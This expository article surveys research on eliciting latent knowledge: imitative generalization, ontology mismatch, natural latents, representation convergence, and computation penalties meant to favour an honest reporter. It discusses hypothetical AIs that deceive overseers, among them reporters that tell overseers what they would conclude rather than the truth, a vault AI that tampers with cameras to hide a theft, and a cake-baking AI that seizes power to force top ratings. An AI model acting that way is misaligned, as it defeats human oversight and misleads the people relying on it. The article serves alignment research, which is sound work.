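Even if developers found Z\* and people could use it, the developers would still need honest answers from the vault's predictor. The ARC report presents Z\* as a way to improve the reporter's training labels, after two simpler ideas. Each idea is meant to add videos for which the direct translator answers correctly and a copy of some less-informed person answers incorrectly.

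| Who operates the vault and labels the videos | Reporter that now gets labels wrong | Reporter that still matches the labels |
|---|---|---|
| A person who plans their own tricks | One that copies an ordinary observer | One that makes the best use of what people already know |
| A person whom AI assistants have taught more science | One limited to what people already knew | One limited to what the assistants could teach people within the budget |
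| A person who reasons with Z\* | One limited to what the assistants could teach | One that copies a person who reasons with Z\* |

### An operator who knows the trick

Planning a trick is easier than recognising one, as in the example of the camera's hundred weaknesses. Christiano and colleagues give the extreme example of an operator who encrypts a message. An observer with the same knowledge and intelligence could take exponentially long to recover it.

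A reporter that copies the observer therefore does badly, but one that applies more resources to the same human knowledge may not. Suppose the operator's tricks fool observers in 200 of 1,000 videos, and fool the predictor too in 20 of those. A copy of the observer gets 200 labels wrong. The direct translator gets 20 wrong, because it can report only what the predictor has worked out. In the other 180 videos, the predictor has recognised a trick that a person devised, so a reporter with similar resources could recognise it using only human concepts. That reporter would also get 20 wrong, so training on these labels would not favour the direct translator over it.

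The reporter fails when the vault corrupts its own memory through an effect in transistors that no person knows about. Because it has learned to answer as an operator would, it may answer like an operator who chose the harmful actions by chance and noticed nothing wrong. Christiano and colleagues concede that this coincidence is too improbable to be the best explanation of what happened. A better explanation might be that someone has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI is choosing the actions, but they think this would be an even worse basis for the answers.

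### Gradient descent against science

AI assistants could teach the operator about transistors. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean anything people do to improve their understanding of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment. An operator who has learned about a new effect can use it in a trick and label the result correctly, but a reporter limited to what the operator knew before will get that label wrong.

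How far this goes depends on how efficiently science produces knowledge compared with gradient descent, which doesn't have to proceed in steps that people understand. Their steps don't correspond, so there is no particular reason for both to need the same resources to reach the same knowledge. Science may be more efficient for some kinds of knowledge and gradient descent for others.

The report's example of knowledge that may favour gradient descent is protein folding, where explaining a shape may take far more computation than predicting it. Suppose that training a predictor takes 100 units of computation, and that training assistants to teach people everything the predictor has learned would take 1,000. Developers with only 110 units would have to leave most of the teaching undone. Christiano and colleagues imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks,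 and all people know about those networks is that they predict well.

This shows only that gradient descent might be more efficient. In the game between builder and breaker, the builder could still win by arguing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, about as efficiently. Christiano and colleagues would accept that as a valid move, but they don't see how the builder could make the case.

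*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* questions whether needing a lot of computation should count as a defeat for these methods (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, the full name of amplification). The counterexample was surprising because it showed only that the methods might need a lot of computation, rather than that they had a fundamental flaw. The diamond's owner has no competitors, and saving computation is no help if the vault loses the diamond, so a sensible developer would use as much computation as a reliable reporter requires. Alternatively, AIs could debate the vault's actions before a human judge, so that the actions wouldn't be chosen by an inscrutable search.

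The objection is right about the diamond, so debate and amplification look more useful than the word "counterexample" suggests. A moderate extra cost might not matter in the wider world either. If training the reporter costs a tenth as much as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's cost adds only about 9% to the total. But the gap in the protein example could be larger than a factor of two, and competing developers may not pay for a factor of ten. A larger budget might also fail, because nobody has shown that people with AI assistants would eventually discover everything a network has learned.

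### An operator who uses Z\*

Imitative generalization would let people adopt what gradient descent finds. Developers would search for Z\*, using roughly as much computation as it takes to train the ordinary predictor. An operator with AI assistance would then use Z\* to run the vault and label the videos.

If Z\* describes the transistor effect, the operator can deliberately corrupt the memory chips, remove the diamond while the camera shows it in place, and label the video "the diamond has gone". A reporter limited to what science could have taught within the budget will get this label wrong, which is how adopting Z\* defeats the previous bad reporter.

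Christiano and colleagues also mention a form of debate that might achieve the same thing. The debaters would propose whole models of the world, and developers would score each proposal by how well it fits the data. A single move would be about as large as the network making it, so the debate would be very unlike an exchange of short statements before a judge.

### The argument in five steps

Christiano and colleagues do not set out the case for an honest reporter as a single argument, and they reject its conclusion in the worst case. Their reasons for hope can still take this form:

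1. The labels come from informed overseers, who reason with Z\*.
2. A reporter that copies an uninformed person gets some of these labels wrong.
3. To match them, a reporter needs the knowledge in Z\*.
4. The cheapest source of that knowledge is the predictor's own internal state.
5. Training therefore favours a reporter that uses the predictor's concepts.

**Informed overseers supply the labels.** This premise holds only if the search succeeds and people can use what it finds. The ARC report assumes both for the sake of argument, but argues that the premise could still fail because the best Z may have no concept of a diamond, which would leave people unable to answer the question.

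Even a Z\* that keeps the concept doesn't let people see anything new. Friedl and colleagues distinguish two ways in which one observer can know more than another. The first is to have an observation the other lacks. In their example, astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. The second is to interpret the same data better. In their other example, a drone's operator receives the same laser-scanner measurements as its AI but can't interpret them. Z\* helps in the second way, by letting people draw better conclusions from the video and the actions, so they will remain unsure wherever that evidence doesn't settle the question. An operator who planned the trick also has the advantage of knowing the plan.

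**Copying an uninformed person produces errors.** The report accepts this premise, since these errors are how Z\* defeats the earlier reporters. The premise holds only if the training data includes videos in which Z\* changes the answer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 videos show tampering through the transistor effect, and an uninformed person would miss all of it. A copy of that person would get those 100 labels wrong.

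This difference also makes labelling mistakes less dangerous. If the replica in the earlier example fools even the informed overseer, the direct translator gets five labels wrong, while the copy of an uninformed person still gets 100 wrong. However, the mistakes still favour a reporter that copies the informed overseer.

**Matching the labels takes the knowledge in Z\*.** If a label depends on whether a pattern of memory access corrupts a chip, a reporter needs some information about when that happens to keep getting the label right. It could memorise the 100 videos, but it would then fail on new examples. Christiano and colleagues also set aside absurd rules, such as answering correctly except in 2022, when the reporter says "banana", because they expect regularization to eliminate them. Regularization is any change to training that discourages needlessly complicated solutions.

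However, to predict the labels, a reporter needs to know only the parts of Z\* that affect them. Predicting the labels for a hundred videos about memory chips doesn't require learning what Z\* contains about lenses. If the vault later deceives the camera through its lens, a reporter trained on these videos might miss it. Developers would therefore want operators to use as much of Z\* as possible in their tricks. The premise also fails if a reporter can use a shortcut to predict the informed overseer's answer.

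**The predictor is the easiest source of the knowledge in Z\*.** The reporter never receives Z\* itself. It could try to reconstruct that knowledge from the labels, but people can supply perhaps thousands of labels, whereas the search for Z\* may have used billions of examples. The predictor has learned from data on that scale, and the reporter is already connected to it.

Storage requirements also favor the direct translator. If Z\* needs to be about as large as a network, as Christiano came to think, a reporter with its own copy would need roughly as many weights as the predictor. The direct translator needs only enough weights to locate each human concept in the predictor's state.

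A similar argument applies to computation. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising reporters that take a long time to answer. They observe that a human simulator has to work through a person's whole picture of the world even for one simple question. The predictor has already worked out what happens in the vault in order to forecast the video, so the direct translator can reuse the result. This advantage may grow with the predictor, because a larger predictor does more work that the translator doesn't have to repeat. But finding the answer in a very large predictor also takes computation, and Christiano and colleagues give counterexamples in which translation takes more computation than simulation.

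**Training favours the predictor's concepts.** The labels alone cannot establish this. The proofs by Friedl and colleagues apply to any evaluator, including one who reasons with Z\*, so an AI that simulates this better evaluator can still earn full reward. Better labels mean that a dishonest reporter has to copy a better evaluator, but whether training produces copying or honesty depends here on which takes less computation. The theorem does not cover methods that favour whichever of two equally capable AIs uses less computation. Developers would have to make sure that training does favour that reporter, for example by penalising computation time.

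A reporter can also use the predictor's concepts without being honest. It could read from the predictor that the vault controls the camera, and use this to work out that no overseer will notice the theft. It would then answer that the diamond is safe. The fourth premise makes the reporter likely to draw on the predictor, but doesn't determine how it uses the information.

Christiano and colleagues would be happy with a weaker result, in which the best reporter contains an honest translator mixed with tricks for scoring well. They might be able to extract the translator by using imitative generalization a second time. People with AI assistance would take the reporter's place in training and try to get the best score, penalties included, while a search looked for the information that helped them most. That information should include how to translate the predictor's concepts. Developers would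 then ask the same people to use the translation to answer truthfully, without the tricks.

This plan is speculative. Christiano and colleagues see a less than 50% chance of improving the penalties enough to produce such a reporter. The search would also have to find the tricks about as well as gradient descent does, and in a form people can use, so the doubts about whether imitative generalization can be competitive also apply here.

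### The informed overseer as a product or a labeller

The process in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* produces a model that imitates people who use Z\*, and there is no separate reporter. Barnes describes the model's answers as approximating what a person would say after looking at all the data in D. Developers can question this model directly or use it to supervise other systems that know more than an unaided person.

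The ARC report keeps the original predictor and uses the informed overseers only to label videos. Their labels train a reporter that reads the predictor's state, in the hope that the reporter will remain honest even where the overseers would be wrong.

The same model can therefore count as a success in one version and a failure in the other. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and the video contains no evidence of the theft that Z\* could help an informed overseer interpret, so the overseer concludes that the diamond is safe. A model that copies this conclusion has done what Barnes trains it to do, but in the ARC version it is a bad reporter, because the predictor's state shows that the diamond is gone.

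Barnes's version avoids the choice between two reporters, but it can work only as well as people use Z\*. Using it to supervise the vault safely would require a Z\* that gives people essentially everything the vault's predictor knows. The ARC version can tolerate gaps in Z\* if the reporter learns to translate in general, but this assumes much more about how the reporter will behave beyond its training data.

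The ARC report also combines the two methods in a larger plan, which it illustrates with Cakey, an AI trained to make delicious cakes. Once Cakey is intelligent enough, it seizes power and forces people to give its cakes top marks. To avoid this, developers would use imitative generalization to search for instructions that let people with AI assistance bake equally good cakes. If those instructions included an opaque simulation of the world, a solution to the reporter problem would translate it into human concepts. People could then judge whether a predicted future was safe, and developers would use their scores to train a replacement for Cakey.

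### Turner's reverse proposal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, suggested approaching the problem from the other side. Imitative generalization gives people a better model of the world and leaves the predictor as it is. In Turner's *ELK Proposal*, people's beliefs stay as they are, and the predictor has to do part of its thinking in a simulated person's model of the world. Turner assumes that the simulation is perfect. If the simulated person gets a third of the thinking time, a forecast proceeds as follows:

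1. The predictor works on the forecast for a third of the time.
2. An encoder translates the predictor's state into the simulated person's beliefs, and the simulated person reasons from them for another third.
3. A decoder translates the conclusions back, and the predictor completes the forecast.
4. The encoder translates the predictor's final state into the simulated person's beliefs once more, and a reporter reads the answer to the question from them.

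Training leaves the simulated person unchanged and adjusts everything else to improve both the forecasts and the answers. Turner hopes that an encoder which conveys what is really happening will make the simulated person more useful in the second step. The simulated person in the fourth step would then find out from the same encoder that the diamond has gone, even if they could never have worked out how.

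In the five-step argument, honest translation has to be the easiest way to match the labels. Turner adds a reward for honest translation through the forecasts. The reporter's job also becomes easier, because it only has to read a person's beliefs, which stay the same size however large the predictor becomes. After training, developers could skip the second and third steps and give the predictor all the available time. This would keep the system competitive, unless the predictor had learned to reason less effectively to be easier to translate.

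Turner considered several ways training could go wrong. The encoder might translate honestly during the forecast but switch to an ordinary person's conclusions when answering. To prevent this, *ELK Proposal* varies the moment of the handover and the share of thinking the simulated person does, so that forecasting and answering look alike to the encoder. The encoder might also put the right answer among beliefs that otherwise make no sense. So during training, the simulated person would think for a variable time before the reporter reads the answer, which should expose the incoherence.

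Evan Hubinger found a counterexample that Turner accepted as definite. The encoder could work out what imaginary cameras would show and give those pictures to the simulated person. In training, the pictures would be accurate and would help with the forecast about as much as a direct translation. Later, the vault might find a plan that would fool the imaginary cameras as well as the real ones. The encoder would pass on what the imaginary cameras showed, and the reporter would answer that the diamond was still there.

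Other objections are that the simulated person may not need to understand the situation at all. Leo Gao pointed out that translation probably requires more resources as the predictor grows, while simulating a person requires a fixed amount. The encoder might then do better by setting the few beliefs that the questions concern and using the rest of the simulated mind to store its own calculations. A commenter suggested that the encoder could show the simulated person several possible videos and ask which looked most realistic, without revealing anything about the diamond. Turner agreed that the current design would lead to such behaviour and did not claim that honest translation was the only way to get the best score.

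Turner was still encouraged that the design defeats the simplest human simulator, which would waste the simulated person's share of the thinking time. But honest translation is only one of many ways a person's model of the world can help with a forecast, and Turner thought it 90% likely that no simple design could exclude all the others.

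## When the best model lacks the concepts people care about

An informed overseer who labels a video "the diamond has gone" has to know which part of Z\* describes the diamond. Christiano and colleagues hope that the search will find a change that improves people's predictions without changing what "diamond" and "robber" mean. For example, the change might add a correct account of transistors to an otherwise ordinary description of solid objects. The method doesn't guarantee this, because the model that predicts best may have no variable for the diamond, or may have a variable with that name but a different meaning.

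In the ARC report's counterexample to imitative generalization, the best model lacks the concepts people care about. This is an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things and categories that a model uses to describe the world. In this counterexample, the search succeeds within its budget and people can calculate with what it finds.

### A diamond in name only

In the vault example, the data are camera pictures, so including a variable for the diamond improves Z's fit only if that variable helps people predict the pictures.

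In the vault model with three variables, the picture shows a diamond with probability 0.901, either because the diamond is in the room or because someone has tampered with the camera. A second model could replace the three variables with one, also called "diamond", that is true with probability 0.901 and always matches the picture. Both models give every picture the same probability, so no amount of this footage can distinguish them. But a person who assumes the second model is true and sees a diamond on the screen will be certain that it is in the room, because that model has no variable for tampering.

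People would reject a substitute this crude, but they could miss the same substitution in a model with billions of numbers. Even if they noticed it, the model's slightly better predictions for each picture could still outweigh their prior, as with the white pixel rule in the dog example.

When a variable is missing, people at least know that they cannot answer. Christiano and colleagues consider it just as bad for a variable's meaning to change, and worse if nobody notices, because the overseers would then confidently keep giving wrong labels.

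The overseers can still predict the camera's video because they know that the model takes in actions and outputs video, and they can carry out the steps in between without knowing what any of the quantities refer to. But this tells them nothing about what the camera misses. Labels that describe only the screen are no use for training the reporter, because the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers about the screen.

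### A world made of cells

Christiano and colleagues state the problem precisely using the Game of Life, a simple artificial world devised by the mathematician John Conway. It is a grid of cells, each of which is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

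The people in the example see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 square, and they explain these counts in terms of objects. An A has size 4 and stays still. A D has size 5 and moves diagonally, so a D at position (4, 10) will be at (5, 11) four steps later. An E has size 13 and moves along rows or columns. For confusing counts, people have the catch-all categories "active" and "stable", and they believe that an active region emits a D on 2% of steps.

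The predictor works with the cells themselves. It considers possible histories of the whole grid, discards those that contradict the counts so far, and predicts the next counts from the rest. Suppose that imitative generalization gives people this model as Z\*, and that in one history a square is empty except for five live cells. Anyone who applies the rules will get the following:

| Step | Live cells (row, column) | Count |
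|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,2), (2,3), (3,1), (3,2), (3,3) | 5 |
| 1 | (2,1), (2,3), (3,2), (3,3), (4,2) | 5 |
| 2 | (2,3), (3,1), (3,3), (4,2), (4,3) | 5 |
| 3 | (2,2), (3,3), (3,4), (4,2), (4,3) | 5 |
| 4 | (2,3), (3,4), (4,2), (4,3), (4,4) | 5 |

After four steps, the original shape has moved one row down and one column to the right. A person can continue the calculation and predict exactly when the count will begin to fall in this square and rise in the next. They still can't say whether the square contains a D, because the rules mention only cells. They can't tell from the count either, since five live cells can also form a pattern that never moves. Once somebody tells them that a D is this travelling shape, which players of the game call a glider, they can find every D by searching the grid for it.

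They could also fall back on their old method of looking at the predicted counts, noticing a 5 passing from square to square, and inferring a D. But this is what the human simulator does, and it gives the wrong answer whenever something else produces the same counts.

In this example, the direct translator has to store each object's cell pattern and check every cell, so its length and running time grow in proportion to the size of the pattern. The human simulator needs only people's beliefs about how objects behave. Christiano and colleagues expect its length and running time to grow more slowly than the pattern, because they assume that people's observations become coarser as the objects get larger.

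Suppose, with invented numbers, that translation takes n units for an object of n cells and human inference takes 1,000 + 10√n. For the five-cell D, translation takes 5 units and inference about 1,022. The two are equal at about 1,370 cells. For an object of a million cells, translation takes 1,000,000 units and inference only 11,000. A penalty on long or slow reporters would therefore favour honesty for the small object and the human simulator for the large one. Christiano and colleagues say only that this is possible. Also, a large pattern that repeats a small one would have a much shorter description than its size suggests.

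### Lower-level, higher-level and messy mismatches

In the Game of Life, the AI's model is at a lower level than people's concepts. In physics, this would be like an AI that models the world as atoms while people think in terms of solid bodies and fluids. Christiano and colleagues find such cases useful as examples but not very likely, and they expect them to be relatively mild. Scientists who track how the new structures make up the old ones might learn such a model more efficiently than gradient descent, and suitable penalties might pick out the right translation fairly easily.

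The AI's model could instead be at a higher level. It might forecast the long-term future from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through societies, without representing what any individual believes or wants. Someone could in principle derive facts about individuals from it, and the AI should be good at predicting what individuals say. But an overseer who wanted to know whether a particular person was content would find no variable for that in the model.

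Christiano and colleagues worry most about models that are neither higher-level nor lower-level than people's concepts. Such a model might mix rules about how to think with beliefs about the world, or reason directly from a tangle of correlations that has no levels. Examples are hard to give almost by definition, so they point to large language models, in which people in 2021 could recognise only a little of the computation. They thought models might become harder to understand as they surpassed people. Cammarata more recently estimated that most neurons in one open language model have a single main function if their positive and negative activity are treated separately, which is some evidence against this. But other researchers still think neurons mix several unrelated features, and descriptions of single neurons don't explain how neurons work together.

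A model that has learned human language must have something that corresponds to the word "diamond", or it couldn't predict what people write. But this may only be a prediction of human speech, so the model could still lack the concept of a diamond. Christiano and colleagues fear that it will become less and less clear whether a model uses words to express its own beliefs or to predict what a person would say. For the vault, a variable that predicts what a person would say is the wrong one, because a person fooled by the camera would also say that the diamond is there.

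Christiano encountered this problem because he hoped to use imitative generalization to learn what a dangerous agent would know without creating the agent. If the agent cares about something that is simple only in its own model of the world, people who are given that model may still be unable to tell whether a proposed action is dangerous. Matching the variables in the agent's model to those in people's own model became a separate research problem, which ARC calls ontology identification. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues could not say whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of getting a model to report what it knows.

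### Waiting for the meaning to click

People may need much less effort to understand a model than to discover it. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens who simulate our universe give us their code, a computer that can run it, and a program that turns the results into a video of us walking and talking. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the code on its own. With the running code, people might need only a few years to learn which parts of it correspond to everyday things. The right correspondence might be obvious once somebody found it, and developers could then use it to train the reporter.

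This is easy to believe of the Game of Life, because people who plotted the cells would soon see a five-cell shape crossing the grid at the same angle and speed as a D.

Christiano and colleagues think it could happen in general too, but they don't accept that as a solution. They want a procedure by which people could recognise a correct correspondence for any model the breaker might propose. The procedure may be much too slow to use, as long as a team with enough time could carry it out. Without such a procedure, the overseers have a model that predicts very well, questions about a diamond, and some cases in which they are sure of the answer. They had the same things before imitative generalization, with the original predictor in place of Z\*. If they search for a correspondence that fits the known cases, they may find one that infers from the predicted video what a person would conclude.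 Z\* was supposed to improve the labels for training a reporter, but people need a reporter for Z\* before they can write those labels.

Some natural tests of a correspondence fail in this way. One older proposal was to match the states of the two models so that they change over time in the same way. Suppose the world is in state X, but tampering makes every sensor show state Y. People who trust the sensors expect the world to go on as it would from Y. Translating X as Y therefore gives an excellent match, as Christiano and colleagues point out, while the correct translation, "the sensors show Y but something else is true", gives a worse one.

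The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes an attempt to replace the click with a procedure. Scientists have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and know nothing about cells or rules. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were unrelated, A would fire and B would fire 100 steps later on 0.0001% of steps. This actually happens on 0.01% of steps. The scientists guess that something travels from A to B and call it a glider. They then train a model that reproduces the sensor readings, including this pattern, so whatever causes the pattern should have a counterpart in the model.

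To find it, the scientists search for an argument, based on how the model works, for why the pattern is so common. An argument that treats the cells as independent predicts no excess. Adding that a certain group of five cells sometimes appears on the diagonal and meets no obstacle raises the predicted rate to about 0.004%, which is the right order of magnitude. For each new case, they check whether those events took place in the model. If so, a glider passed; otherwise, something else set off the sensors, perhaps a machine built to imitate a glider.

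This would be a real advance on hoping for a click, because a computer could do the checking even in a model that nobody understands. But ARC lists several difficulties. The argument includes how gliders normally form, so a real glider from an unusual source would fail the check. The scientists would then be detecting unusual events rather than gliders. The check might also reject every new case. Each one has some feature that was rare in training, and an argument limited to cases without that feature would leave out the new case while still explaining nearly all the training data. ARC had ideas for both problems but was not sure they would work.

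### Keeping the learned models narrow

The transistor example suggests another reply. Perhaps people need gradient descent only for well-defined subjects, with one learned model for transistors and another for protein shapes. Each model's inputs and outputs would be quantities that people already understand. Overseers would use these models as tools and do the rest of their thinking with their own concepts, so "diamond" would keep its meaning.

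Christiano and colleagues raise this hope only in a footnote and then set it aside. It is unclear how people would combine the narrow models, or how narrow a model has to be to be safe. For example, heat from a motor might disturb a memory chip, which might then alter the camera's picture. People using separate models of motors, chips and cameras would discover this only if they knew which quantities to pass from one model to the next. A single model of the whole vault could learn the connection from the data. If it predicted better for that reason, some developers would use it, and ARC wants a method that is safe even if they do.

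This is probably the most practical reply for a developer who can accept somewhat worse predictions. AlphaFold already works this way, since biologists know what a protein's shape means even if they can't follow how the network arrived at it. The reply is little help with the planning AI in the vault, which is useful because it foresees how everything in the building interacts.

### Concepts that good learners might share

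A more ambitious reply is that the best model will usually contain people's concepts, because they are good concepts for anyone to have. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has long argued for the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many kinds of minds learning about the same environment arrive at much the same concepts. If he is right, a mismatch as bad as ARC's worst case should be rare.

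Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about when two models must share a concept. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between them by a latent, which is a variable in the model that nobody observes directly. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers, whichever latent Bob has chosen. Her latent has to meet two conditions:

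- **Mediation:** once the latent is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is one, to a close approximation. Any sizeable portion of the gas is enough to measure the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the exact state of one portion gives almost no further information about the state of another some distance away.

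Bob's latent accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. By redundancy, this includes Alice's latent, so Bob's latent determines hers. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so his latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's only if X₁ and X₂ each determine hers.

The theorem also covers approximate cases, with the error measured in bits (one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss). In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone tosses a biased coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this. The second batch of tosses leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

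This tolerance for small errors is useful in science, but it is a problem in the vault example. Let X₁ and X₂ be two frames of the video, each of which shows a diamond if the diamond is there or someone has tampered with the camera. Alice's latent is "the diamond is in the room" and Bob's is "the picture shows a diamond". With the probabilities used earlier, a single frame leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the diamond. The theorem therefore guarantees that Bob's latent leaves at most about 0.023 bits, which looks like an almost perfect translation. But all the remaining uncertainty comes from the one case in 1,000 in which the diamond is gone and tampering hides its absence. Bob's model can satisfy the guarantee and still lack the only distinction the owner cares about. More sensors would reduce the error in ordinary conditions, but not when all of them falsely indicate that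 the diamond is there.

Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that some sets of observations have no natural latent. Where one exists, the theorem guarantees only that a translation is possible. People still have to do the "hard work" of matching words to latents, which is the problem the click was supposed to solve. Wentworth and Lorell do give an informal reason to expect natural latents in trained systems. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the connection between two things, so a system that can pass on only a little information should tend to use it.

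Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends this kind of result to models with many concepts. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* illustrates it with 36 points that fall into four clusters. One model has a variable for the centre of each cluster, so describing a few points takes only the variables that concern them. Another model generates all 36 points from a single block of random numbers. It may imitate the data just as well, but it scores much worse under condensation because describing even one point takes the whole block. If two models have perfect scores, their concepts match when each concept is taken together with the more general ones above it. The guarantee is weaker for imperfect scores, because part of a concept may have ended up in neighbouring ones.

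The search in imitative generalization rewards good predictions, not good organisation, so only the human prior would favour the model with clusters in this example. Developers could add a score for organisation to the search, but if the best predictor were badly organised, they would have to accept worse predictions to get a well-organised one.

### What trained networks have in common

Whether capable systems converge is an empirical question. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when one has learned from images and another from text. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence for shared concepts. They also argue that babies must already have most of a concept before they hear the word for it, because they can learn the word from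 a handful of examples.

Part of the evidence from networks was an artifact of how researchers measured similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common measures give higher scores to networks that represent each input with more numbers, even if the networks are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to match well by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that images no longer went with their texts, recomputed the scores, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

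They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with matching texts. The table gives the correlation between the language models' ability and their similarity to the vision models.

| Measure of similarity | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | The overall arrangement of all the items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The overall shape, after rotating one arrangement to fit the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
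| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which ten items are closest to a given item | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The representations of more capable models are more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and found the same pattern for video.

The correction is disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting for the choice of the best match among many layers can by itself remove a trend, so they regard convergence of the overall arrangement as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between local and overall similarity hard to interpret. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that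 some of the apparent alignment may be spurious correlation, and that researchers need to study how a system uses a representation before they can say what it represents.

Even if the stronger hypothesis were true, it would only partly reassure the vault's owner. Two networks that agree about neighbours will both place a photo of a diamond near other photos of diamonds, but both may also place a photo of a good replica there. The measures average over ordinary images and texts, so they hardly test the rare cases in which appearance and reality differ. The networks also learned from pictures and writing that people chose to produce, which may explain much of their agreement. A network trained mainly on the voltages inside a building would be less likely to share human categories.

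The evidence makes one version of the counterexample, in which the model has no concept of a diamond, less likely in practice. A system trained on large amounts of human data will probably have something close to that concept, and some interpretability tools may find it. The evidence is much weaker against the version in which a variable's meaning changes, so that it tracks the diamond in every ordinary video and the picture of the diamond in the rest. Either version is enough to defeat the method under ARC's rules, and none of the replies has yet shown how overseers would detect the second.

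## Whether a cheaper simulator of the informed overseer remains

Suppose Z\* keeps the concept of a diamond, and informed overseers use it to label every training video correctly. Training could still produce a dishonest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues describe in a footnote as making the best inferences it can in the best model of the world that people can understand. Once overseers have adopted Z\*, that model is Z\*, so the reporter simulates the informed overseer. It takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, and answers with what someone who believed Z\* should conclude from them.

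A simulator of the informed overseer can try every trick that follows from Z\*, as far as its computing budget allows, just as the reporter checks for all hundred camera weaknesses. It therefore avoids the oversights that reveal a copy of an ordinary observer.

It fails when the vault uses facts that are missing from Z\*. Suppose Z\* describes how certain patterns of memory access corrupt the chips, but omits that a certain sequence of motor movements makes the camera repeat an old picture. The predictor has learned both effects. Operators use the memory trick in training, and the direct translator and the simulator both report the theft. Nobody knows about the motor trick, so nobody uses it on purpose. If it happens by accident, the overseer sees a diamond on the screen and labels the video "safe", which counts against the translator. After training, the planning AI finds a plan that uses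 the motor trick. The translator would report that the diamond is gone, while the simulator would report that it is still there.

More labels from the same overseers cannot favour the translator, so something else about the training has to.

### What each answer costs

One option is to penalize computation, as described earlier. The translator can reuse the predictor's inferences, while the simulator has to infer the hidden causes from the video by trying many explanations.

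The figures in the table are invented. They count one step each time a reporter reads or updates a node, a single variable in a model. The predictor has 10¹³ nodes.

| Reporter | Nodes it uses | Passes over them | Steps per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 10¹¹ of the predictor's nodes | 1 | 10¹¹ |
| Simulator of an overseer with a small adopted model | 10⁷ | 100 | 10⁹ |
| Simulator of an overseer with a large adopted model | 10¹⁰ | 100 | 10¹² |

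A penalty on computation favours dishonesty if the overseer has adopted the small model, because simulating the overseer then takes a hundredth of the computation that translation does. If the overseer has adopted the large model, simulation takes ten times as much computation as translation, so the penalty favours honesty.

More generally, suppose the predictor has M nodes and the translator reads a fraction r of them. The adopted model has N nodes, and the simulator goes through it p times. Translation is cheaper when

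N / M > r / p

With r = 0.01 and p = 100, honesty is the policy that takes less computation as long as the adopted model has more than one ten-thousandth as many nodes as the predictor, which is 10⁹ nodes in this example. The adopted model can therefore be much smaller than the predictor.

As in the Game of Life comparison, enlarging the predictor helps the simulator if people's model stays the same size. Imitative generalization could prevent this, because a developer with the resources to train a larger predictor could also search for a larger Z\*. The ratio of N to M might then stay above the threshold, unless translation also becomes harder. That could happen if the larger predictor describes the world in less familiar terms, because the translator may then have to read a larger fraction of its nodes.

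The computation needed for simulation depends as much on the number of passes as on the size of the model. Exact inference about the real world is infeasible in general, since it would include problems such as recovering an encrypted message, so Christiano and colleagues see some chance that simulation will continue to require a lot of computation. But the penalty applies only to the questions asked in training, and these may be easy. Suppose a typical training question concerns only the memory chips, and the simulator can answer it with ten passes over 10⁸ nodes. Although the whole adopted model has 10¹⁰ nodes, simulation then takes 10⁹ steps, which is again 100 times fewer.

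Harder questions help only if the predictor can answer them. If an operator hides a trick behind a code that the predictor can't break, the translator has no answer to report, and both it and the simulator get the question wrong. The useful questions are those that the predictor must solve to forecast the video and that the simulator would have to solve again from scratch. Developers would need many such questions with correct labels.

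The simulator may also learn shortcuts. If a quick check detects every harmful pattern of memory access in the training videos, the reporter can use it instead of reasoning through the physics in Z\*. Christiano and colleagues point out that the training data must make translation a better way to save time than any such shortcut.

Making Z\* usable can also conflict with making it computationally demanding to simulate. People can use an enormous Z\* only if each question requires a small part of it. If a reporter can find that part as easily as the overseer's assistants can, it doesn't have to go through the rest. A Z\* with 10¹⁰ nodes could then take no more computation to simulate than a much smaller one.

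None of this shows that simulation will take less computation in practice. Christiano and colleagues are much more hopeful about this counterexample than about their earlier ones, and they cannot rule out that a clever dataset could give the translator a large enough advantage.

### Predicting what people will believe

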